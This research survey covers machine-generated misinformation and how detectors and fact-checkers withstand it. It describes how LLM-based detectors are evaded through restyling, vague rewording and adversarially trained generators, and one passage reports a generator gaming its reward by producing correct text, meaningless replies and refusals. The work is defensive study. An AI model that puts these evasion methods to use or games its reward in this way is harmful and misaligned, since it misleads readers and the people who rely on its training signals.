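Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, measured how much detectors depend on style by having GPT-3.5 rewrite true test articles like a tabloid and false ones like a mainstream news outlet. All 13 detectors they tested did worse on the rewritten articles, and one lost 38 points of F1. Their own detector, SheepDog, trains on each article together with two restyled versions, one sober and one sensational, and is penalised when its verdicts on the versions differ. Because the machine-written versions include true and false stories in each style, neither tone nor machine authorship predicts the label. SheepDog also trains on a language model's explanations of why the false articles are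 false.

The table shows F1 scores on three collections. PolitiFact covers political claims, GossipCop covers celebrity stories, and LUN contains reliable news alongside satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

| Detector and test articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, restyled | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog, restyled | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog without restyled training articles, restyled | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
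| RoBERTa, original | 87.4 | 74.1 | 82.1 |
| SheepDog, original | 88.4 | 75.8 | 93.0 |

Nearly all of SheepDog's advantage under attack comes from the restyled training articles. Without them it is hardly better than plain RoBERTa, whereas removing the explanations lowers its score by less than one point. The results on the original articles are better evidence of transfer, since nobody had altered those articles for the test. SheepDog gained 11 points on LUN, where the test articles come from publishers absent from the training data, but only one or two points on PolitiFact and GossipCop, where the test articles were the most recent fifth of each collection. Plain RoBERTa had probably learned the house styles of particular websites, which did not help it classify articles from new ones.

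A detector trained on a fixed set of styles might adapt only to those styles. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, therefore had a language model propose new styles during training. Their method, AdStyle, measures how much each style confuses the current detector. It then chooses styles that are confusing, preserve meaning and differ from one another, and repeats the process over ten rounds.

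On restyled PolitiFact articles, AdStyle reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for SheepDog and 0.85 for an ordinary detector. Its advantage was larger when labelled data were scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact data, fewer than 80 articles, AdStyle scored 0.78, SheepDog 0.65 and the ordinary detector 0.61. On GossipCop with all the data, AdStyle led SheepDog by only half a percentage point. Park and colleagues also tested attacks that used a different language model from the one that restyled the training articles. AdStyle averaged 0.91 and SheepDog 0.89, so AdStyle had not merely learned to handle one model's style.

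The average AUC under attack fell by only about 0.01 when Park and colleagues picked at random from the proposed styles, but by about 0.06 when they stopped telling the language model how earlier styles had performed. Training against difficult restylings did not make the detector worse on unaltered articles, at least in the PolitiFact collection, where the complete method scored 0.946 and the ordinary detector scored 0.936.

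### Transfer to real misinformation

A detector can resist changes of style and still be unable to tell which claims are true. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) describes a test that removes almost every stylistic clue. The researchers paired questions with correct or wrong answers and turned each pair into a statement. For a museum that opened in 1974, the true and false statements might differ only in the date. Detector performance was up to 39.8% lower on datasets that required factual knowledge than on AntiVax, a standard misinformation dataset. SheepDog's training method teaches a detector to give the same verdict on different versions of a claim, but the detector can still be wrong about all of them.

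*MegaFake* provides only limited evidence on whether training on generated falsehoods helps detectors catch human-written ones. Its legitimate articles are machine-written too, some of them polished versions of real articles and others summaries of several, so a classifier cannot pick out the fakes just by detecting machine writing. The best classifier that Wang and colleagues trained labelled 92% of the test articles correctly, but the training and test articles both came from *MegaFake*. Some of the dataset's labels are also doubtful.

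*MisSynth* (2025) reports more encouraging results on a narrower task, identifying the logical fallacy in an argument that misrepresents a scientific finding. It retrieves passages from the misrepresented article and has a language model write fallacious arguments based on them. Further training on these examples significantly improved a language model's results on MISSCI, a benchmark for this task. Basing each example on a real article should make it less formulaic. However, identifying a fallacy is different from deciding whether a claim is true, and *MisSynth* warns that synthetic data can produce models that excel on AI-generated misinformation but remain vulnerable to real-world misinformation.

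The same concern applies to misinformation that combines text and images. *XFacta* (2025) argues that datasets built with simple rules or AI models fail to capture the complex strategies of people who create misinformation, and that leakage affects many existing datasets, including real ones. It instead offers a moderately sized collection of recent, real examples for evaluation. Testing detectors on such a collection would show whether generated training data had helped.

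### When generated data help and when they harm

The best evidence is for using a language model to vary features of a story that should not affect the verdict, such as its style. Training on sensational versions of true stories helps teach a detector that sensational writing can be accurate, and training on machine paraphrases of true stories helps teach it that machine-written text can be accurate too. This is especially valuable when fact-checked examples are scarce. Generating new falsehoods has a weaker record. It can help if the falsehoods resemble human-written ones and people check them, as with PropaNews, but the gains so far have been modest.

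Machine-written training text is most likely to harm a detector when it all has the same label. A developer who has machine-written falsehoods but no machine-written truths may do better to leave the falsehoods out. Even when developers have both, Su and colleagues advise keeping the machine-written share of the training data below the share in the text the detector will check. Developers may not know the share in that text, and it can change as more journalists use language models, so they would need to check it repeatedly.

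A single accuracy figure can hide all of these problems. Separate results for true and false articles, by people and by machines, would show whether a detector is relying on who wrote an article instead of whether it is true. The human-written falsehoods in the test should be newer than the training data, and the generated ones should come from a model that played no part in training. Wei and colleagues also want evaluation to go beyond accuracy on fixed datasets, partly because attackers increasingly keep a deceptive message while changing the surface features that detectors rely on.

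## Does it help to train the generator and the detector against each other?

A fixed set of generated articles becomes less useful once a detector has learned to recognise them. *Adversarial training* is meant to avoid this by repeating a cycle in which a generator writes false articles, a detector learns to catch them, and the generator adapts to the improved detector. AdStyle, the restyling method by Park and colleagues, works similarly but changes only an article's style. The systems in this section also change facts or revise their own instructions. Their detectors improve, though some of the gains are small, and the same process makes their generators better at avoiding detection.

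### The original game

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which researchers first used to produce images. The detector D gives each example a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the example is real and not the work of the generator G. *Language Modeling with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives the objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

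min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂))]

Here x is a real example, x̂ is a generated one, and E means the average over many examples. The detector is trained to make the total as large as possible and the generator to make it as small as possible, so this is called a minimax game. Suppose the detector gives a real article a score of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2. The total is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, where 0 would be perfect. If the generator improves until its article scores 0.6, the total falls to about −1.02. A detector that can only guess, and so gives every article 0.5, gets about −1.39.

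Like the Grover test, the formula separates real examples from generated ones, not true claims from false ones. Training a misinformation detector this way therefore also requires a rule that keeps the generator's articles false.

### Why the original game worked badly on text

An image generator can make a pixel very slightly darker, and calculus shows whether that would raise or lower the detector's score. A text generator can't change words in such small steps. It can write "1974" or "1984" but not a blend of the two, so the same calculation can't show which way to change the text.

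Researchers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, in which the generator tries different texts and treats the detector's score as a reward. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) lists several difficulties with this. The generator has a great many possible next words to choose from, good rewards are rare at first, and a single score for a whole text does not show which words affected it. If a story about a museum scores 0.2, the problem could be the date, a quotation or the tone.

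Reinforcement learning was also unstable, and generators often suffered from *mode collapse*, producing only a few kinds of text. A detector trained against such a generator would practise on only those few kinds. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (*Language GANs Falling Short*, 2018) found that early reports of success had often measured the quality of the sentences but not their variety. On one popular measure, a model could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. They built a text GAN that combined improvements from several earlier ones and tried 300 combinations of settings. An ordinary language model, tuned with a sixth as many trials, still gave a better trade-off between quality and variety.

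*ColdGANs* (2020) reported the first successful training of text GANs, achieved by restricting how widely the generator explored. By then it was also possible, and simpler, to start with a language model that already wrote well and train it only to deceive a detector.

### RADAR

RADAR, a system from 2026, trains a generator and a detector against each other. The generator changes one or two facts in a real news article while keeping the journalistic style. The detector, a much smaller classifier, then scores the original and the altered version.

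RADAR's generator and detector can both retrieve passages from a database of about 811,000 real news articles. RADAR's developers removed the originals of the test articles from this database. The generator uses the passages as examples of realistic news writing, and the detector uses them as evidence. If the generator has changed a museum's opening date from 1974 to 1984, the detector may find the correct date in another outlet's report.

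Instead of only a score, the generator receives a short written critique of its last attempt. It also learns from earlier articles that fooled the detector. The detector learns by minimising its cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For each article, y is 1 if the article is real and 0 if it is fake, and p is the detector's estimate of the probability that it is real. A fake that the detector rates at 0.1 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one rated at 0.9 adds about 2.30, so the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. With equal numbers of real and fake articles, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the total in the minimax game, so the detector's side of the game is unchanged. The generator's side is different because the generator learns from words and examples, and needs neither a gradient from the detector nor reinforcement learning.

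RADAR's first version had one generator, with four billion parameters, and ran for six rounds. These are the detector's AUC scores, where 50 is chance:

| Who could retrieve real news | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Generator only | 68.7 | 74.8 |
| Detector only | 70.9 | 80.3 |
| Both | 72.3 | 87.0 |

Without retrieval, six rounds of competition added less than two points. This makes sense, because a detector that sees only the article can't learn from practice when a particular museum opened. Giving the detector retrieval made the largest difference, and training it against a better-informed generator then added nearly seven points more. Progress was not perfectly steady, because the generator sometimes found a change that worked until the detector caught up.

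The written critiques mattered much less. Removing them lowered the final score from 87.0 to 85.3, removing the successful examples lowered it to 85.2, and removing both lowered it to 84.2. The test set has only 402 true and 402 false articles, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

RADAR also did better than three general-purpose language models of seven or eight billion parameters, which scored between 62 and 74 with access to the same database. But nobody had trained those models for this task, so the comparison does not show how much of RADAR's advantage came from training the generator and detector against each other.

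### What better evidence can do without training

The test articles come from *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024), which adapted only the generator and kept the detector fixed. GPT-4o rewrote NBC News stories from March 2024 over six rounds. After each round, it received an explanation from the detector, which was also based on GPT-4o and retrieved evidence. The detector's AUC fell from 82.4 on the first round's articles to 64.9 on the last round's. Five detectors based on different models all did worse on the later articles, so the effect of the changes was not limited to the detector that supplied the feedback.

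When Chen and colleagues gave the GPT-4o detector Google search results instead of passages from their news database, it scored 86.1 on the last round's articles, close to RADAR's best result, without any adversarial training. People with access to Google judged 99 of 100 articles correctly. For altered news stories, a better search may therefore help about as much as several rounds of training. The two methods could be combined, although a small detector that works from its own database would be cheaper to run on many articles.

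### Later tests of RADAR

A later version of RADAR trained on 500 seed articles for five rounds and used three generators of about four billion parameters each. Its detector was also tested on articles by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, which had played no part in training, and transferred to them better than the detectors it was compared with. This is evidence that the detector had not simply memorised one generator's habits. However, the test did not cover a new kind of attack, because GPT-5.3 Instant had the same task as RADAR's own generators, which was to put a few believable errors into a real news item and keep the neutral style. It also had examples of such rewrites to follow.

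The later version analyses results by how closely the retrieved passages matched each article's wording. Where the match was weakest, the AUC was 60.9 with or without retrieval. Elsewhere, retrieval raised the AUC by 9 to 11 points, to between 63 and 70. All these scores are far below the first version's best result of 87, which may therefore depend on details of its set-up. For example, the first version's training procedure searched for evidence about a fake article by using the original true article as the query, which a real platform would not have. The developers later changed this so that each fake served as its own query.

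### Competing instructions

In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) revise only the models' written instructions and leave their parameters unchanged. The framework, SALF, has a language model reword existing false stories. The detector is a staged debate in which copies of another language model argue for and against the story in opening statements, questions and rebuttals, and closing statements. A judge, also a language model, then decides whether the story is true. A written assessment of the debate replaces the numerical loss, and proposed changes to the generator's instructions replace the gradient.

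The generator was very effective against existing detectors. The table shows F1 scores for recognising fake stories from Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, the collection of celebrity news. ENDEF is a small trained classifier designed not to rely on the names in a story, and ARG combines a small classifier with a language model's analysis.

| Detector | Weibo21, original | Weibo21, reworded | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, reworded |
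|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3 | 18.6 | 45.2 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.3 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 11.9 |
| ENDEF | 71.1 | 49.5 | 61.1 | 58.7 |
| ARG | 76.4 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 56.5 |

The language models lost most of their ability to recognise the fakes, while ENDEF hardly changed on GossipCop. A small classifier trained for the task can evidently be harder to mislead than a general-purpose model given only instructions, at least when the attack changes the wording. The rewording also misled people. In a test with 100 reworded and 100 real GossipCop stories, the evaluators' F1 for fake stories was 21.4, compared with 61.5 for the original fakes. They judged that 98% of the reworded samples kept their original meaning.

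The defender gained much less. After one update, the debating detector caught 21.7% of the reworded Weibo21 stories, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of the GossipCop stories, up from 44.9%. Tian and colleagues report these gains as increases of 7.3 and 7.7 points in F1, but the test contained only fake stories, so the detector may just have become more likely to label any story fake. The update also helped the defender by giving the debaters the part of the generator's instructions that described its strategy, which a platform would rarely know about a real propagandist.

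The generator also seems to have recovered quickly. On GossipCop, about 55% of its stories got past the debating detector in the first round and 59% in the second. If the second figure is for the updated detector, as the published algorithm implies, the generator had more than made up for the detector's improvement. Tian and colleagues stopped after that round because the generator's combined score for evasion and unchanged meaning had risen by only 0.015, less than their threshold of 0.05. The small rise shows that the generator was improving slowly, but it doesn't show that the detector had become good.

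### Does the generator need to keep improving?

A detector trained over several rounds gets more training as well as harder examples, so a fair test must separate their effects. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task. Its detector reads a document and decides whether an answer contains a *hallucination*, a claim that the document contradicts or does not support. This is similar to finding an altered fact when the evidence is already available.

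They trained one detector against a generator that kept improving and another against a generator that stayed the same, with the same total amount of reinforcement learning. The scores are F1 averages over 11 tests:

| Stage | Improving generator | Fixed generator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rounds began | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| After one round | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| After two rounds | 84.4 | 73.6 |

Further training against the fixed generator made the detector much worse, whereas further training against the improving generator still helped. But a developer who checked the results after each round could have stopped training against the fixed generator when the detector scored 83.3, so the real advantage of the improving generator was 1.1 points, not 10.8. In a separate experiment with a larger model, the detector's score rose from 70.1 to 72.9, 73.8 and 74.3 over three rounds, so most of the gain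 came in the first.

The experiment also shows why the generator needs a rule that keeps its text false. Yang and colleagues rewarded the generator when the detector missed its hallucinations, and checked that each answer either conflicted with the known facts or added unsupported claims. When they removed these checks, the generator learned to give correct answers, which earned high rewards because the detector rightly did not flag them. None of ten sampled answers then contained a hallucination, compared with nine of ten when the checks were in place. Even with the checks, the generator at one stage began giving meaningless replies and refusals, which could pass, and the researchers had to add a penalty for them. In misinformation research, a generator that learned to write true text would fill the training set with true articles labelled false.

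### How general is the robustness?

These experiments are evidence that a detector can become better at catching the kind of falsehood it trained against, including examples from another model, but they are only weak evidence that it would resist misinformation in general.

RADAR's generators are small, and its developers had too little hardware to test much larger ones. Its test articles all come from one American news outlet over about two weeks. More importantly, every fake is an altered version of a real report, so accurate coverage of the same event usually exists somewhere. An invented event may have no such coverage, and a misleading article made of accurate facts contains no false statements for the evidence to contradict. Poorly matching passages brought no benefit, which suggests that RADAR would have trouble with stories that other outlets have not covered. Chen and colleagues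 also caution that their generated articles may not resemble human-written misinformation.

A detector may also forget old attacks while it learns new ones. In each round, RADAR's first version trained the detector on that round's fakes but none from earlier rounds. Yang and colleagues' detector may have forgotten some of what it had learned. Its average score rose over two rounds, but its score on examples from RAGTruth fell from 93.5 to 88.1, even though its initial training data appear to have come from the same collection. The larger model improved on RAGTruth throughout, so forgetting isn't inevitable. Developers could check for forgetting by saving the fakes from every round and testing the final detector on all of them. Mixing some old fakes into later rounds might prevent it.

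Training the two against each other produces an evader as well as a detector, and whoever runs the system has to decide what to do with the evader. Improving the detector can make the evader more dangerous. Chen and colleagues found that after six rounds, articles written using explanations from a detector that could retrieve evidence lowered the AUC to 64.9, compared with 71.4 when the detector could not retrieve evidence.

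## What do generated attacks reveal about fact-checking systems and campaign detectors?

A fact-checking system ought to be harder to mislead than a detector that sees only the text, because it compares each claim with outside evidence. Generated attacks can test whether it is. Researchers can also plant generated messages among real ones to test whether a program that looks for coordinated campaigns finds them.

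### Testing retrieval and verdict separately

An automated fact-checker uses a claim's wording in two stages. The *retriever* searches for evidence with it, and the *verifier*, a classifier, compares it with that evidence and gives a verdict. If a reworded claim gets the wrong verdict, either stage could have caused the error.

Leite and colleagues therefore test each stage separately. To simulate a perfect retriever, they give the verifier the correct evidence, which is already identified in their datasets. They also give it the claim without evidence, to see how far it relies on the claim's wording. To test the retriever, they use the claim as a search query and measure *recall at five*, the share of the correct Wikipedia pages that appear among the first five results.

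They measure damage to the verdict by the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

ASR = (number of claims in C that get a wrong verdict after rewording) / (number of claims in C)

Here C is the set of claims that the verifier judged correctly before the attack. Suppose a verifier correctly rejects 90 of 100 false claims, then accepts 18 of those 90 after a model rewords them. The ASR is 18/90, or 20%. The other ten claims are excluded because the verifier had already misjudged them before the attack.

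Researchers can calculate the rate separately for false claims that the verifier comes to accept, which Leite and colleagues call evasion, and for true claims that it comes to reject, which they call sabotage. A propagandist spreading a falsehood needs evasion. Sabotage matters too, because somebody might want accurate reports flagged. It also matters because ordinary people often state true things in a heated or one-sided way, and a system that rejects those statements is wrong even if nobody is attacking it.

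### From 23 techniques to 15

The attacking model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reworded each claim with all 23 techniques in the SemEval 2023 catalogue. The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, two standard collections based on Wikipedia. FEVER claims average about eight words or word fragments and have one or two pieces of evidence each. FEVEROUS claims are about three times as long and have about four pieces of evidence, including tables and lists. The test used 6,666 claims from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, all clearly true or clearly false.

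A trained annotator checked whether the techniques preserved the labels by reading 690 reworded claims, 30 for each technique, alongside the correct evidence but without the original claims. Eight techniques failed because at most 80% of their claims kept the original label. Appeals to fear did worst. The annotator could not verify 28 of the 30, presumably because the rewording had turned factual statements into warnings. Straw man arguments and exaggeration failed for much the same reason.

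The other 15 techniques accounted for 450 of the checked claims. Of these, 406 kept their label, 37 had become impossible to verify, and seven had changed from true to false or the reverse. Some techniques were close to the cutoff. Appeal to time failed with 24 correct labels out of 30, and name-calling passed with 25.

### Random and worst-case attacks

The main verifier was a small version of RoBERTa. With the correct evidence supplied, its accuracy on the original FEVER claims was 0.943. Accuracy fell to 0.764 when the attacker chose techniques at random, and to 0.164 when it chose the most damaging of the 15 rewordings for each claim. On FEVEROUS the corresponding figures were 0.894, 0.726 and 0.250. A neutral paraphrase by the same attacking model lowered accuracy on FEVER only to 0.912, so machine rewording alone does not explain the drop.

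Two larger verifiers, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, lost about as much accuracy as RoBERTa. So did a copy of Llama 3 8B that was not trained on either collection, which makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from learning the quirks of FEVER. Changing the attacking model made almost no difference. RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVEROUS was 0.726 against Qwen's random attacks and 0.727 against Llama's.

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, and RoBERTa's attack success rates show that they behave very differently:

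| Error and choice of technique | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted, random | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| False claims accepted, worst case | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| True claims rejected, random | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| True claims rejected, worst case | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

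Random techniques mostly harmed the verification of true claims. On FEVER, the verifier accepted 30.6% of false claims without evidence and 7.0% with it, but its rejection of true claims rose from 21.7% to 39.2%. Leite and colleagues suggest that persuasive wording makes a claim match its evidence less well, and that the verifier tends to treat a poor match as a sign of falsehood. This tendency would also help it reject false claims, but partly because of their wording rather than because the evidence contradicts them.

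The set-up may have made this worse. The verifiers could answer only "true" or "false", and the researchers had left out claims for which the evidence was insufficient. The annotator had a third option and used it for about 8% of the reworded claims. A system with a "not enough evidence" verdict, like those in the AVeriTeC competition, might have given that verdict to some of the claims that these verifiers rejected.

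Much of the gap between 7% and 75.9% comes from the number of attempts. If each of 15 rewordings had an independent 7% chance of misleading the verifier, at least one would succeed for 66% of claims (1 − 0.93¹⁵). On FEVEROUS, where the random rate was 3.9%, the same calculation gives 45%, close to the measured 43.4%. A worst-case attacker can succeed with ordinary rewordings, given enough tries and a way to see which one worked.

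The average figure is the better guide to ordinary misuse. The worst case matters if an adversary can query the system repeatedly or run a close copy of it, as anyone can with an open-weight verifier. An operator could limit queries, but that would not help against an adversary with a copy. Leite and colleagues chose the worst rewordings separately for each verifier, so their results don't show how often a rewording that misleads one verifier would also mislead another.

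Selecting the worst case for each claim also magnifies labelling errors. About 10% of the checked rewordings no longer matched their original label. If these failures were independent, around 79% of claims would have at least one such rewording among their 15, and around 21% would have at least one whose truth value had changed. An attacker who searches for disagreement between the verifier and the original label will tend to find these rewordings. Some of the "successes" may therefore be claims on which the verifier was right, or on which no confident verdict was possible. The 75.9% is an upper estimate for this set of attacks, and it would be more reliable if someone had checked the successful rewordings specifically.

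### Why vague wording did the most damage

The effects varied greatly by technique, as these results for some of the techniques on FEVER show. The last two columns show how far recall at five fell for two retrievers. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the claim, giving more weight to rare words, while Contriever compares embeddings, so it can match a page that uses different words.

| Technique | False claims accepted, claim only | False claims accepted, with evidence | Recall lost, BM25 | Recall lost, Contriever |
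|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (vague or confusing wording) | 73% | 38% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Repetition | 33% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Flag waving (appeal to group pride) | 51% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Slogan | 74% | 7% | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Name-calling | 12% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Whataboutism | 21% | 2% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Casting doubt on a person or group | 18% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Red herring (an unrelated topic) | 22% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.03 |

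Personal attacks and distractions add material around a claim but usually leave the false detail in place. If a claim states that a museum opened in 1984 and also insults its director, a record of the 1974 opening still contradicts it. Vague wording makes the false detail less exact. A verifier given "in the eighties" has to infer that 1974 falls outside that decade, which is harder than detecting that two dates differ.

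The same loss of detail harms retrieval, because searches depend on names, dates and other specific terms. Obfuscation made BM25 lose more than half of the correct pages on both collections, and Contriever more than two-fifths. The two stages can also fail independently. Repetition was the second most effective technique against the verifier on average, but it hardly affected the search, since it mostly repeats words already in the claim.

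Across all 15 techniques, random attacks lowered BM25's recall at five by 0.174 on FEVER and 0.159 on FEVEROUS. Contriever, which searches by meaning, lost less (0.080 and 0.121), but in the worst case neither retriever's recall at five exceeded 0.09 on either collection. Claim length does not explain the differences between techniques. Red herrings added about ten words or word fragments per claim and rarely misled a verifier with evidence, whereas obfuscation left the length almost unchanged.

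Leite and colleagues measured the stages separately and never passed the retrieved pages to the verifier, so they did not test the combined effect, which they describe as a complete failure of the fact-checking system. The claim-only results give a rough idea of what could happen when a search finds nothing useful. A full system might do better, for example if it searched again, or worse if it treated an irrelevant page as support.

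### Is a vague claim still the same false claim?

A false claim can become true if its wording is vague enough, as with the museum that "opened in the twentieth century". Before that point, a reasonable reader might judge some versions either way. A vaguer claim rules out fewer possibilities, which leaves a fact-checker less to refute.

The annotator judged that 28 of the 30 obfuscated claims had kept their label and that the other two were unverifiable. This is reassuring but imprecise, because only about half of the 30 claims were false. Even if none of 15 false claims became true, the real share that do could plausibly be as high as one in five. The annotator was also instructed to identify the central factual assertion and judge that, which is a generous way to read a vague sentence. Leite and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that human fact-checkers disagree a good deal about vague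 claims. So part of the 38% probably reflects real uncertainty about what the claims mean, although it seems unlikely that all of it does.

A propagandist who replaces a precise falsehood with a vague one may get it past a fact-checker, but the claim loses some of its content. Readers might still come away with the false impression, or with very little, but the study measured only how machines responded.

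Other features of the test limit how far the results generalize. It used isolated Wikipedia claims, all in English, without the context that surrounds a claim in a news article or social media post. All the models were small, with about eight billion parameters or fewer. A stronger verifier would probably handle an inexact date better, and a stronger attacker might make better use of techniques that failed here.

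### Possible defences

More evidence seems to help the verifier. When given evidence, it accepted 38% of the obfuscated false claims on FEVER but only 15% on FEVEROUS, which has more than twice as much evidence per claim. However, FEVEROUS claims are also longer, so they may have kept more checkable details after rewording.

Training the verifier on reworded claims is an obvious next step, but Leite and colleagues did not try it, and they caution that such training does not always restore accuracy. The experiments on style suggest it could work if the training data included both true and false claims for every technique. Training only on false ones would probably make the verifier reject persuasive true claims even more often.

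Another option, which requires no further training, is to tell a language model what to look for. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) gives a model definitions of the six groups of persuasion techniques. The model first records which groups appear in a text and explains why, then uses that analysis to decide whether the text is disinformation.

They tried the method with five models from 2024 on five collections of news articles and social media posts. Two of the collections contained only articles published after the models' training data ended. The average F1 rose from 0.711 to 0.815. It rose from 0.715 to 0.842 for articles and from 0.700 to 0.758 for posts. Doing both steps in a single instruction gave 0.765. Most of the improvement did not depend on the detailed catalogue, since a version with only a general definition of persuasion averaged about 0.79.

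The method helped little when the models found no persuasion in a text. Their average F1 on these texts was 0.392, compared with 0.368 without the method, and one model did considerably worse with it. A falsehood without obvious persuasion still needs to be checked against evidence. Persuasion is also a weak sign of deception by itself. The models found at least one group of techniques in 92% of the disinformation but also in 72% of the credible texts, and they found appeals and slogans about equally often in both.

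Modzelewski and colleagues tested their method on ordinary published texts, not on claims reworded to mislead a fact-checker. The method might help a verifier disregard insults or appeals to popularity, but those techniques already did little harm when evidence was available. It could also make a verifier more likely to reject true claims written in persuasive language, which was already the more common error. A model could also restate a claim plainly before checking it. This could remove a slogan's emphasis but not recover a date that vague wording had left out. The best response to such a claim may be to report that it is too vague to check.

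All of these defences depend on the evidence being sound, but Wei and colleagues also describe attacks that plant misleading documents in the collections a fact-checking system searches.

### Finding a campaign instead of a message

A propagandist with many accounts does not need any single message to stand out, so campaign detectors look for signs that accounts are working together. Real campaigns make poor test material because outsiders seldom know exactly which accounts took part, and platforms restrict data sharing. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues therefore assembled artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones.

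Language models have made campaigns harder to detect, because every message can now have different wording. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (November 2026), Grimme used a GPT model to write messages and planted them in real streams of posts. Several detectors then estimated whether each message was machine-written, and RoBERTa did best. Grimme combined these estimates by time, user and topic, which revealed clear patterns of small planted campaigns.

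Combining estimates can work even when the detector judges single messages poorly, as an earlier study, *Lost in Transformation* (2023), also found. Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine-written messages but also 20% of human ones. In an ordinary hour with 1,000 human messages, it flags about 200, give or take a dozen or so. If a campaign adds 200 machine-written messages, the total rises to about 320, well outside the normal variation. Most of the flagged messages are still by people, so the detector would be a bad basis for removing any one of them. If the campaign adds only ten messages, the expected increase is six, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. *Lost in Transformation* similarly found that detection depended on a large amount of artificial content spreading at the same time.

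Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted campaigns, because nobody has a full list of the machine-written election posts. People also use language models to polish sincere opinions, and a burst of such posts after a debate could resemble a campaign.

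A different approach looks for similarities between accounts and ignores authorship. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels among up to 195 real Telegram channels, using posts from the summer of 2025 about the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. Each planted channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's message. They tried 20 combinations of style, timing, size and other features, and generated each campaign three times.

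Detectors that look for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting were nearly perfect when a campaign had the feature each one looks for, and close to chance when it didn't. A detector that compares the meaning of posts, using embeddings of English and Russian text, did much better. It adjusts for how much each channel publishes, because large news channels covering the same events produce many similar posts. It had an AUC of 1.00 against every campaign with four message posts per channel per day, including those that mixed the two languages.

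Quiet campaigns were harder to detect. With one post a day and a vague message that contained no distinctive names, on average only 10% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign when its channels paraphrased a common text, and only 3% when each restated the message in its own voice. The AUCs were still 0.94 and 0.87, respectively. At an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of the 195 real channels, or roughly 12, rank above a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill the top ten.

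To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector would have had to flag 16.6% of the real channels too. It wrongly flagged 30% of the alternative-geopolitics channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector based on shared words instead flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war in June 2025, though there were only eight. Channels that relay the same agencies resemble one another without secret coordination, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend reporting errors for each community and caution against using these detectors without human review.

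They also ran the test in a simulation where a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Against a paraphrase campaign with four message posts per channel per day, the detector based on similarity of meaning had an AUC of 1.00 in the real data but about 0.6 in the simulation. The planted channels published more cover posts in the simulation, which hid their messages somewhat, but the main reason seems to be that the simulated channels' ordinary posts were so alike. Even with no campaign present, these channels' typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. A researcher who tested the detector only in the simulation would have concluded that it was useless. Campaigns on real platforms might also become harder to detect as more people write their ordinary posts with the same few models.

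## Is generated propaganda as persuasive as propaganda written by people?

In experiments with short articles and messages, language models have usually persuaded readers about as well as people have. In live text conversations, recent models are more persuasive than expert humans, mainly because they can make more claims in the same time. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to read or chat, so it shows how messages affect the people who read them, but not how many people would read them outside a study.

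### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly decide who sees a message, then ask everyone how far they agree with its *thesis*, the main point it is meant to get across. The people who did not see the message form the control group. Since chance alone decides who is in which group, the two groups should hold similar views beforehand, and the effect is a subtraction:

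effect = agreement among people who saw the message − agreement in the control group

Without a control group, a researcher could mistake views that people already held for persuasion. Some researchers give the control group a *placebo*, something unrelated to read, watch or discuss. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned some participants to watch an unrelated video, to watch a video of a human advocate arguing for a policy on college tuition for immigrants, or to talk with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. Researchers can tell whether the chatbot persuaded anybody by comparing it with the placebo. The comparison with the advocate is less informative about who argues better, because the advocate's video lasted at most a minute and viewers could not reply.

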